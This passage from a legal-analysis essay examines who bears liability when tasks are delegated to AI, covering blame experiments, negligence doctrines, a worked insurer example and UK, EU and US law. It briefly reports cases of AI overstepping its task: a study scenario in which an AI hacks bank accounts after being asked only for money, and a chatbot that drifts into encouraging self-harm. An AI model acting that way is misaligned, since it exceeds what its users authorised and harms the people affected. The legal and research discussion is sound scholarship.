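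People can make errors when checking an automated system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept the system's output or actions even when other evidence contradicts them. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which everyone followed a robot guide during a simulated fire instead of taking a clearly marked exit, even those who had just seen the robot malfunction. People also find it hard to keep watching a system that seldom fails. Htin recounts that before the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

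Reviewers can become less careful as the technology improves, because they have less reason to stay alert when they find an error in one file in a thousand than in one file in ten. A delegator who relies on human review should therefore find out how many errors the reviewers catch, for instance by adding known mistakes to their files. If she merely assumes that they will notice errors, she is partly responsible for their failure to check because she arranged the delegation poorly.

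### The person nearest the failure

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to such reviewers. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

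A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test vehicle was driving itself at night, with one safety driver, when it hit her as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its software had failed to classify her as a pedestrian. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

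Htin regards Vasquez as a "liability sponge" for the design's failures, and argues that her distraction was to be expected of someone passively monitoring a mostly reliable machine. This is only partly persuasive, because the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. Vasquez also had a clear duty to watch the road, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But the board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their predictable loss of attention. Those are faults in how Uber delegated the task, and no one at the company faced a criminal charge for them.

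People in Vasquez's position may also blame themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI aid left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The aid never removed the right action, but in the last emergency every action led to a crash.

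Participants with only one possible action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The responsibility they assigned to the AI's developer did not differ significantly between groups. According to the abstract, neither did the responsibility they assigned to the AI itself, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

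Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided some meaningful choice remains. But no choice in the last emergency was meaningful, because the drone would crash whatever people did. Those with two or more options still felt responsible. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers a second button that makes no difference. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The one-option group made better decisions in the earlier emergencies, so its members had probably crashed fewer drones and had less to feel responsible for.

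Observers can also blame a person more for a team's mistake when her teammate is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,800 people stories in which a two-person bank lending team made a harmful mistake and it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible if her teammate was an AI than if it was another human, even when they imagined being her. They seem to have thought that the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. The researchers did not preregister the four studies, which all concerned bank lending, but the effect appeared in every one.

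People blame human intermediaries with little power in a similar way. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a variation on the division game in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People punished the intermediary more, and the delegator less, than when the delegator chose an unfair outcome directly.

### Whether delegators escape

How much a delegator specifies seems to strongly affect how people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people about a user whose AI obtained money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had asked for the hacking, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74.

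This leniency is partly fair, because a user who asks for money has not asked for a crime. But it could also benefit a user who expects the AI to break the law and is careful not to ask it to. The die-roll studies suggest that such vague instructions also make people more willing to cheat. Carro and Lagnado had only about 50 people judge each version of one story, so the size of the effect they found is uncertain.

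If an AI cannot legally be at fault, any blame people place on it has to be reassigned to others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms such as an AI deleting a business's data. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide it again among the victim, the user and the company offering the system. One juror first gave 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 45% for the user and 30% for the company.

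In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This is partly arithmetic, since the remaining shares must all grow when the AI's share is removed. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift away from the company in 26 of 95 judgments. The user in these stories had often given the AI its task, so some delegators ended up with more of the blame.

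The worry that people will become scapegoats for an AI's mistakes is compatible with the worry that people will escape blame by delegating to one, because the two usually concern different people. The experiments support the first worry for people who work beside an AI or supervise it. They support the second mainly for people who set a goal and leave the method open, and they offer little evidence that a machine shields a delegator better than a human subordinate would. No experiment measured how people divide blame between a manager who set up the delegation and an employee who had to watch over it, as in the Tempe case, where only the employee faced criminal charges.

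## When is it negligent to hand a task to an AI system?

After a crash like the one in Tempe, an injured person can sue the organisation that arranged the delegation and argue that handing the task over at all was negligent. There is no settled doctrine of negligent delegation to AI, so her lawyers would have to adapt older rules about careless choices of contractors, employees and equipment.

### Choosing a contractor

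A homeowner who hires a roofer is not usually liable if the roofer carelessly drops a slate on a passer-by, except for a few duties that the law does not let people pass on. But she may be liable for hiring him if she could easily have found out that he was incompetent. Under section 411 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, anyone who hires a contractor for work that will endanger others unless it is done skilfully must take reasonable care to find a competent one.

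English courts apply much the same rule. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), the club hired a two-man stunt team for a fireworks night. An unpaid helper with no training in pyrotechnics was filling a tube with gunpowder when it exploded and burned him badly. The Court of Appeal held the club liable for failing to take reasonable care in choosing a contractor. The team had no liability insurance, and the club had let the show go ahead without a written safety plan.

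Like the club, an insurer choosing a claims system may lack the expertise to inspect the product, but it can ask how the system has performed on claims like its own and who checked the figures.

The analogy is weaker in other ways. A qualified roofer can probably repair most roofs, but the insurer has to ask about an AI system's record on each type of claim separately. Excusing a careful homeowner also makes sense partly because the passer-by can sue the roofer, while the victim of an AI system's error may have nobody comparable to sue.

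### Hiring an employee and keeping one

An employer is liable for most wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired them. American courts recognise a separate claim that the employer was negligent in selecting, training, supervising or retaining someone. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the companies responsible for an apartment complex made very few enquiries before hiring a manager who had convictions for armed robbery and burglary. They gave him a passkey, and he used it to enter a tenant's apartment and rape her. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the companies. It reasoned that how thoroughly an employer must investigate depends on how much danger an unfit employee would pose in that job.

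An AI system's authority and access are the equivalent of the passkey. A system that only sorts claims needs less testing than one that can refuse them.

The insurer's continuing choice to leave its system running is like an employer's choice to keep an employee, which the rule on retention covers. An employer that keeps a driver on after several crashes can't defend itself by pointing out that the driver passed a driving test.

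A court could reasonably expect the insurer to test a system more thoroughly than an ordinary employer tests a job applicant, because a system can decide 5,000 old claims in an afternoon and no applicant would agree to do that before starting work. The insurer also has to repeat its tests, since a developer's update can change the system's behaviour overnight, even if its name stays the same.

The main obstacle to using this rule is a technical legal requirement in many American courts, which allow a claim for negligent hiring only if the employee committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or assault). An AI system has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort.

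### Entrusting a dangerous thing

The most familiar negligent entrustment cases involve cars and guns. Under section 390 of the Restatement, it is negligent to supply something to a person if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person is likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or some other failing. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

This rule can apply to AI in two ways. If a hospital gives a dosing tool to a nurse it has not trained, the tool is the dangerous thing and the nurse is the unfit user, so the rule applies more or less as it stands. If the hospital instead gives an AI system control of the infusion pumps, the pumps correspond to the car and the AI to the drunk friend. That comparison captures what is wrong with the hospital's choice, but a court would have to extend the rule because it concerns supplying things to people.

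The rules on entrustment also require less of a delegator than the rules on hiring do. Someone lending a car must act on warning signs she has, such as the smell of whisky, but she does not have to look for them. An insurer that never tested its system might therefore escape liability for entrustment even though it would be liable for negligent selection.

Section 307 of the same Restatement avoids most of these difficulties. It treats the use of "an instrumentality, whether a human being or a thing" as negligent if the user knows or should know that it is so incompetent, inappropriate or defective that using it creates an unreasonable risk to others. Under this wording, it doesn't matter whether an AI system is more like a human worker or a machine. "Inappropriate" covers a system that has no defect but is unsuited to its task, and "should know" covers the insurer that skipped its tests.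 But section 307 is only a general principle, and a Restatement binds only courts that have adopted it.

### A German rule that reverses the burden

Under all these rules the claimant has to prove that the choice was careless, which is hard when the delegator holds the test results. Section 831 of the German Civil Code instead puts the burden of proof on the delegator. Someone who uses another person to carry out a task must compensate third parties for harm that the helper unlawfully causes in doing so. She avoids liability if she proves either that she took reasonable care in selecting the helper and, where it was her job, in supervising the work and providing equipment, or that the harm would have happened even with such care.

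Under this rule, the helper must have acted unlawfully but need not have been at fault. The rule suits AI better than the American rule on hiring, because it makes no sense to ask whether a claims system was careless. The insurer would have to produce its test results or pay.

However, the section is about using another person, and German courts apply it to helpers who follow the principal's instructions, which generally excludes independent firms. Applying it to software would require an analogy, which some German scholars support and others reject. The defence can also be too easy for a large company, which could once excuse itself by showing that it had carefully chosen the manager who chose the worker. German courts have limited this defence by developing separate duties of proper organisation. Without them, an insurer might escape liability for a bad claims system by showing that it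 had carefully chosen its head of technology.

### Europe's attempt at an explicit rule

The nearest thing to an explicit rule on delegating to AI came from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, a 2019 report by an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The group recommended that operators of such systems have a duty to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. In one of its examples, a retailer keeps delivering goods by drone during a storm that forecasters had predicted, and the wind brings a drone down on a passer-by. The group thought the retailer would be at fault for failing to suspend the flights. If the drone flew as well as any drone could in that wind, the fault would lie entirely in the decision to use it.

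In October 2020 the European Parliament put the idea into a draft regulation, which it asked the Commission to propose. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable. Operators of other systems could have escaped liability by proving that they were not at fault. One way was to prove due diligence, which meant selecting a suitable system for the task, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and installing the available updates. All four were required, so an insurer that chose an unsuitable system could not prove due diligence by monitoring it perfectly. The draft combined the American focus on choosing well with the German burden of proof.

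The Commission did not take up this draft. In 2022 it proposed its own AI Liability Directive, mainly to help claimants obtain evidence and prove causation. The proposal would have let a claimant establish fault by showing that someone using a high-risk system had ignored its instructions, but it imposed no general duty to choose a suitable system. The directive was never adopted, and Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, dates the Commission's announcement of its withdrawal to 11 February 2025. He says that the EU is relying instead on its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI.

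That directive concerns defective products, so it applies mainly to developers and other suppliers. If a system has no defect but a company uses it for an unsuitable task, the company's liability still depends largely on national law.

### How much care is enough

Almost all these rules require reasonable care without saying how much care is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had gone ashore, and if he had been aboard he could have called for help in time to save it. Hand reasoned that whether it was negligent to leave the barge unattended depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

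B < P × L

If a precaution would reduce a risk without removing it, one compares its burden with the expected harm that it would prevent.

Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a year, a tenth of which are unusual, and each error causes £500 of harm. Its staff err on 2% of all claims. An AI system errs on 1.5% of ordinary claims but 12% of unusual ones.

| Who decides | Expected errors | Expected harm |
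|---|---|---|
| Humans decide everything | 200 | £100,000 |
| The AI decides everything | 135 ordinary + 120 unusual = 255 | £127,500 |
| The AI decides ordinary claims and humans decide unusual ones | 135 ordinary + 20 unusual = 155 | £77,500 |

If the insurer has been letting the AI decide every claim, sending the unusual ones to humans would prevent £50,000 of expected harm. If identifying those claims and having staff handle them would cost £20,000, failing to do so is negligent by Hand's formula.

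The insurer cannot defend itself by saying that its system is more accurate than its staff on nine claims out of ten. Being more accurate overall might not be enough either. Suppose the AI erred on only 6.4% of unusual claims. If it decided every claim, it would make 199 errors a year, one fewer than the staff would. But giving the unusual claims to humans would prevent 44 errors a year, avoiding £22,000 of harm at a cost of £20,000.

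The insurer may still save money by delegating. If having humans decide everything would cost £60,000 a year more than having the AI decide, the formula would not require it, because it would prevent only £27,500 of harm. But the insurer may not ignore the cheaper arrangement that prevents more harm.

All this assumes the insurer knows the error rates or could find them with reasonable effort. A single overall accuracy figure of about 97.5% would hide the problem with unusual claims. The example also assumes the insurer can recognise unusual claims in advance, though its sorting need not be perfect. If the cost stayed at £20,000, sorting would be worthwhile as long as it caught more than 40% of unusual claims.

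The most doubtful assumption is that staff err on only 2% of unusual claims, because those are probably harder for people too. If staff erred on 8% of them, the precaution would prevent exactly £20,000 of harm, and omitting it would no longer be negligent. But the average harm per error may be far more than £500. If one error in a thousand delayed treatment for a dangerous illness and caused £500,000 of harm, the average would roughly double, and so would the value of the precaution.

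English judges weigh the same considerations but do not apply the formula mechanically. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, because balls had reached the road only about six times in 30 years. Lord Reid thought that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count at all, and that a club should not play on a ground if it could not do so without creating a substantial risk. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a garage worker with sight in only one eye, even if it need not have given them to his colleagues, because an injury to his good eye could blind him.

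Both cases are reasons to be cautious about averages. When the AI decides every claim, nearly half of its errors fall on a tenth of the claimants. An English judge might well think that this exposed those claimants to too much risk, regardless of the total number of errors.

### Errors that nobody at the screen can see

The calculation relies on error rates because the insurer does not know in advance which claims its system will get wrong. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that this unpredictability is a serious problem for negligence law as a way of compensating people harmed by AI.

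Selbst distinguishes systems that imitate human abilities from systems meant to exceed them. If a car's vision system fails to recognise a bus, anyone looking can see the mistake. But suppose a diagnostic system tells a doctor that her patient has a rare disease she had missed. She uses the system because it finds patterns doctors can't, so her disagreement with it is weak evidence that it is wrong. She has to either believe it or not, "almost as an article of faith".

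A person is negligent only if taking more care could have prevented the harm, and this doctor could not have known whether to believe the system, however careful she was. Selbst concludes that whether she acted reasonably must depend on the decision to use AI in the first place. If that decision was reasonable, a court cannot blame her for missing an error that no human could have detected, because that would amount to strict liability.

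His deeper worry is that AI could make people safer and still leave more of them without compensation. In the insurer example, suppose that half of the human staff's errors are careless and that the insurer chose and tested its AI carefully. When humans decide every claim, 200 claimants suffer errors and 100 of them could prove negligence. If the AI decides the ordinary claims, the number who suffer errors falls to 155, but only ten of them could prove negligence, so the number with no remedy in negligence rises from 100 to 145.

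Selbst allows some exceptions. Researchers built a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and let them see which factors it relied on. They found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because these patients notice breathing problems early and get urgent treatment, but relying on it would be dangerous. A doctor who could see the link and failed to overrule the model might well be negligent. People also learn from experience, as staff at Duke University's hospitals did when they developed new expertise in working with a system for detecting sepsis.

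Several other writers think that negligence law can handle unpredictable AI. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted refinements. He points out that doctors have long faced claims in which nobody could be sure whether a treatment had affected a patient's recovery. According to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Herbosch holds that a developer or user can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable, even if the particular error was not.

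Abungu makes a similar proposal for agents that work with little or no human oversight. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might wrongly move a critical heart patient down the list, causing the patient's death. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular chain of events. Abungu thinks courts deciding whether the developer owed a duty should treat it as foreseeable, as a general matter, that such agents can injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse.

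These proposals do not really answer Selbst, because he agrees that the category of harm is usually foreseeable. He gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It made one move so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still playing Go. Likewise, when a diagnostic system fails, it causes the same kind of injury as any misdiagnosis. Foreseeing that kind of injury helps to establish that the doctor owed her patient a duty, but not that she breached it, because she still could not tell whether this diagnosis was wrong. Abungu would leave breach to a detailed examination of the facts.

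A better answer is to examine the decision to delegate. The insurer could not have known that its system would refuse one particular woman's scan, but it could have found out that the system got 12% of unusual claims wrong. Selbst sets this decision aside because someone has already made it by the time the user has to act. That is a good reason not to blame a doctor who has to use whatever system her hospital bought, but it doesn't excuse the hospital.

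Error rates are not always available, however. Selbst notes that if a patient gets worse after a system recommends a personalised treatment, there may be no way to know whether another treatment would have been better. That makes it hard to judge the individual recommendation, but a hospital could still learn something from a trial comparing patients treated with and without the system's help. If it had neither error rates nor trial results, it would have to justify using the system on patients at all.

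Abungu also argues on moral grounds for relaxing the usual test of foreseeability. AI systems are opaque partly because developers have chosen performance over interpretability, so it would be unfair to let them escape liability by pleading unpredictability they created. This argument isn't sufficient on its own, because interpretability has limits, though a developer that can't explain its system still chooses whether to release it. Selbst observes that if the pneumonia model had relied on a link with skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to trust it even though they could see the link.

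Abungu discusses developers and personal injury under US law, but the argument also applies to some delegators. An insurer might choose an opaque system over a comparable one that gave reasons its staff could check, or it might cut its reviewers to save money. It would then have helped create the unpredictability that it later offered as an excuse. The argument is weaker if every suitable system on the market was opaque.

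### What English law probably requires

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 is the fullest attempt so far to say how English courts would deal with these questions. Vos chairs the taskforce, which has the backing of the Ministry of Justice. LawtechUK (2025), the programme under which the taskforce works, says that a legal statement aims to give "the best possible answers to critical legal questions". The drafters set out what they think the law is, and the Law Gazette reported Lavy as saying that they deliberately gave no opinion on what it should be.

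The statement does not bind any court. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the statement's warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice" but predicts that it will be highly influential. That seems likely, because courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the new statement.

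According to Whittaker's summary, the statement's general view is that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products, is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. One reason is that such a model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show its developer should have foreseen a particular one.

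A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the statement's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. This complicates Selbst's point, because the same hard-to-detect error that may excuse the radiologist is a reason to hold the developer responsible.

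The care a user must take extends to the decision to delegate. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that, under the draft published for consultation in January 2026, a court would consider whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* gives the same reading of the draft. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce's core conclusions remained largely unchanged in the final version.

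The draft also dealt with professionals who find it difficult to test an AI system or monitor its outputs. It suggested that courts would sometimes accept that there is a limit to what these professionals could reasonably have done, and would sometimes conclude that they should not have used AI at all, as HSF Kramer explains. The second possibility matters most for delegation, because a professional who cannot check a system may then be negligent for relying on it. How strictly a court would apply this presumably depends on what is at stake.

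The statement seems closer to Herbosch and Abungu than to those who would require a defendant to foresee the particular error. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This conclusion comes from a discussion of whether an AI's unexpected act breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The claimant would presumably still have to prove that the defendant had been careless, although the quotation alone sounds almost like strict liability.

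Much would also depend on how specifically a court described the "kind" of act. It is foreseeable that any claims system might wrongly refuse a claim, but not that it might do so because of a line in a hospital's new footer. The same difficulty arises when tracing a harm back to an earlier choice.

The statement gives claimants some help with evidence. A&O Shearman reports that if an insurer failed to keep records that would have shown why its system refused a claim, a court may draw inferences against the insurer or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This helps claimants much less than the German reversal of the burden of proof, but it should discourage delegators from protecting themselves by keeping no records.

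Courts will not decide every case on negligence. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. According to HSF Kramer, without a contract, English law generally compensates purely financial loss only if the defendant had assumed responsibility towards the claimant. A claimant who loses £500 because of a wrongful refusal would therefore normally sue under her insurance policy. Hand's calculation would matter more if the delay made her ill, or if the insurer had promised to take reasonable care over her claim.

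Contracts can also put the cost on a company that was not at fault. A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but perhaps unable to recover anything from the developer of the foundation model beneath their product. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. It argued that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. When an error comes from a hidden flaw in the model, that is probably the model's developer. When a company gives a sound system an unsuitable task, it is usually the company, because it knows what the task involves and can decide not to delegate it.

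## Who is liable when the choice to delegate was careful?

A delegator who chooses a suitable system, tests it and arranges checks is not negligent, so people the system harms anyway usually cannot sue her for negligence. In the insurer example, having an AI decide the ordinary claims cut errors from 200 to 155 a year but raised the number of claimants with no remedy in negligence from 100 to 145. Claimants could sue for negligence over the half of the staff's errors that were careless, but not over the AI's errors.

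Negligence law has always left some victims without compensation, but it seems unfair that the insurer keeps the savings from delegating while these claimants bear the losses. Lawmakers could instead make the insurer pay without proof that it chose badly, or make the developer pay.

### Treating the system like an employee

Extending an employer's vicarious liability to AI would make even careful delegators pay. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected this extension in its legal statement because an AI system is not a legal person, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. The insurer would still have to pay if an adjuster carelessly misused the system, as Whittaker points out. But if the system wrongly refuses a claim and no employee was careless, nobody has committed a wrong for which the insurer could be vicariously liable.

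In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that American law should treat an AI system as a subordinate and whoever controls it as its principal. An employer can usually bear a loss, or insure against it, more easily than a worker can, and liability gives the employer a reason to choose, train and monitor workers well. These arguments apply at least as strongly to AI, since an AI system has no money of its own. Lior would look for the principals among those best able to influence the system's behaviour. Early in its development that will often be the developer, but as AI use spreads it will more often be the operator. If several parties control the system, each would be liable for the whole loss, so the victim could collect from whichever could pay.

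Making an AI system a legal person would not by itself help the people it harms, because the system has no money. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing AI conduct through agency law can provide the practical benefits of AI personhood without making the system a legal person.

Lior's proposal does not specify what would count as a wrong by an AI system. An employer pays for an employee's careless mistakes but not for mistakes a careful employee would also have made. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest drawing the same line for AI by judging a system's conduct against objective standards, such as reasonableness, because it has no intentions to examine. Their general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI in place of a person. On one reading, the insurer would pay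 whenever its system made an error that a careful adjuster would have avoided.

Suppose this is true of half the AI's 135 errors on ordinary claims, that each error costs a claimant £500, and that tort law covers the loss. The table shows what the insurer would owe in a year if everyone with a good case sued.

| When the insurer pays for the AI's errors | Staff decide everything (200 errors) | AI decides ordinary claims (155 errors) |
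|---|---|---|
| Only if it chose the AI carelessly | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| If a careful adjuster would have avoided the error | £50,000 | about £39,000 |
| Always | £50,000 | £72,500 |

If the insurer had to pay for all of the AI's errors but only for careless human ones, delegating would increase what it owes by £22,500 even though there would be 45 fewer errors. Savings on wages might persuade it to delegate anyway, but the rule would discourage a change that makes claimants safer. Under the careful-adjuster rule, the insurer would still benefit from reducing errors, and 77 or 78 claimants would go without a remedy instead of 145.

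That rule is hard to apply to errors unlike any a person would make, and Ayres and Balkin do not apply it consistently. When they discuss an AI model whose output accuses a real person of made-up crimes, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and treat the model as a possibly defective product. Its designers would be liable only if they were negligent in designing or training it, so careful designers would not be liable for a false accusation that any careful journalist would have checked.

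### Making the business answer for its organisation

Another approach is to hold the business responsible for how it combines people and machines. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, points out that a victim can usually identify the business more easily than the employee who worked with the AI, and that the business usually has more money. Mayrhofer's version of enterprise liability starts from German law and still requires fault, although the term can sound like strict liability.

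The business must take the precautions that are possible and reasonable. It must select, instruct and supervise its staff and its systems, and coordinate the work they do together. It might have adjusters write down their own view of a claim before they see the AI's, or tell them how often the system is right. Mayrhofer would expect more of a wealthy market leader than of a start-up. She also warns that precautions can conflict. For example, training may help staff question an AI's advice, but experience with a system that works well may make them less attentive.

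Under this approach, an insurer could not defend itself merely by showing that it had bought a good system and hired good adjusters. But a claimant would often struggle to prove that the insurer had organised their work badly, because she cannot see how the business operates internally. If the insurer had organised their work well, she would get nothing. Mayrhofer accepts that fault-based liability has limits, and leaves open whether legislators should make liability for AI stricter.

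### Duties that stay with the hospital

English law can already hold a careful delegator liable through non-delegable duties. A person may ask someone else to perform such a duty, but she remains liable if they perform it badly. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce discussed these duties in its final statement but not in its consultation draft.

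The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If the tool has a defect and misses a patient's tumour, the trust may be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, as A&O Shearman explains. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, but it can ask the developer to contribute to what it pays the patient. The patient doesn't have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault, and the trust is better placed than she is to pursue the developer.

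Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the trust can recover a contribution only from someone who is also liable for the patient's injury. If the developer was careful too, the trust may have to bear the whole cost unless its contract with the developer provides otherwise.

It is less clear whether the patient can recover damages at all if nobody was careless. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption listed the conditions for such a duty, and one was that the contractor had been negligent in the work delegated to it. Mishcon de Reya gives a broader account of the taskforce's conclusion, in which the hospital is likely to be liable when an AI causes harm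 that the hospital had a duty to prevent. If courts still require someone to have been negligent, a patient may have no claim when both the trust and the developer took proper care.

Most delegators owe no such duty. Lord Sumption's conditions cover people such as patients and schoolchildren, who are in the defendant's care and depend on its protection. An insurer probably owes its claimants no such duty in tort, but its contract with them has a similar effect because the insurer must pay valid claims regardless of who or what assessed them.

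### Defective products

Strict liability for defective products usually places the cost on the developer or manufacturer. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably excludes pure software because it defines a product as goods or electricity. But if faulty software makes an infusion pump deliver too much of a drug, the patient can claim because the pump itself is a defective product.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers standalone software. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to adopt it into national law, and a victim will sue a company under that law rather than the directive itself. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

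The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic tool could therefore claim compensation, but an insurance claimant who lost only money could not.

An AI system is not defective merely because it gives a wrong answer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a tool that misses one tumour in a hundred may be safe enough if good doctors miss five. A patient whose tumour was missed would then have no claim against the tool's developer, even under strict liability. The developer might also not be liable if the tool worked well on adults, as described in its instructions, but the hospital used it on a child, in which case the fault would lie in the hospital's decision to delegate the task to the tool.

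### Blaming the machine

Some companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming their AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. This was wrong, and the airline refused the discount. According to Lior, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

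The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. It did not have to decide what a careful airline would have owed, so the decision does not make companies liable for everything their chatbots get wrong.

California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

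The section allows every other affirmative defence and expressly permits evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. An insurer could still argue that it chose its system carefully, that the claimant would have suffered the loss anyway, or that the developer was more to blame. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section prevents a company from escaping liability merely because its AI acted autonomously, but the claimant must still prove her case, so a careful delegator may owe nothing.

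### Agents that exceed their instructions

A delegator may also argue that she never asked the system to do what it did. Employers have long had a similar defence. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master was not liable for an accident if the servant driving his cart was "on a frolic of his own". A delivery driver who stops for coffee on her round has only made a detour, so her employer remains liable if she hits a cyclist. If she takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, she is on a frolic, and her employer is generally not vicariously liable.

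Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies this distinction to AI agents as part of a broader scheme of three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. In collaborative planning, the person and the AI divide the work, for instance when the person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means. In autonomous drift, the AI starts pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins encouraging a user to self-harm, though the user never asked for anything of the kind.

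Yao would have courts examine the agent's log to distinguish autonomous drift from a badly chosen means. If a chain of steps connects the harmful act to the user's goal, the agent used an unauthorised means. Yao compares this case to hiring an independent contractor, where the client is generally not liable for methods she didn't control. If no such chain exists, the agent was on a frolic, so the user's liability ends and the developer is strictly liable for designing a system that could depart from its task without checking.

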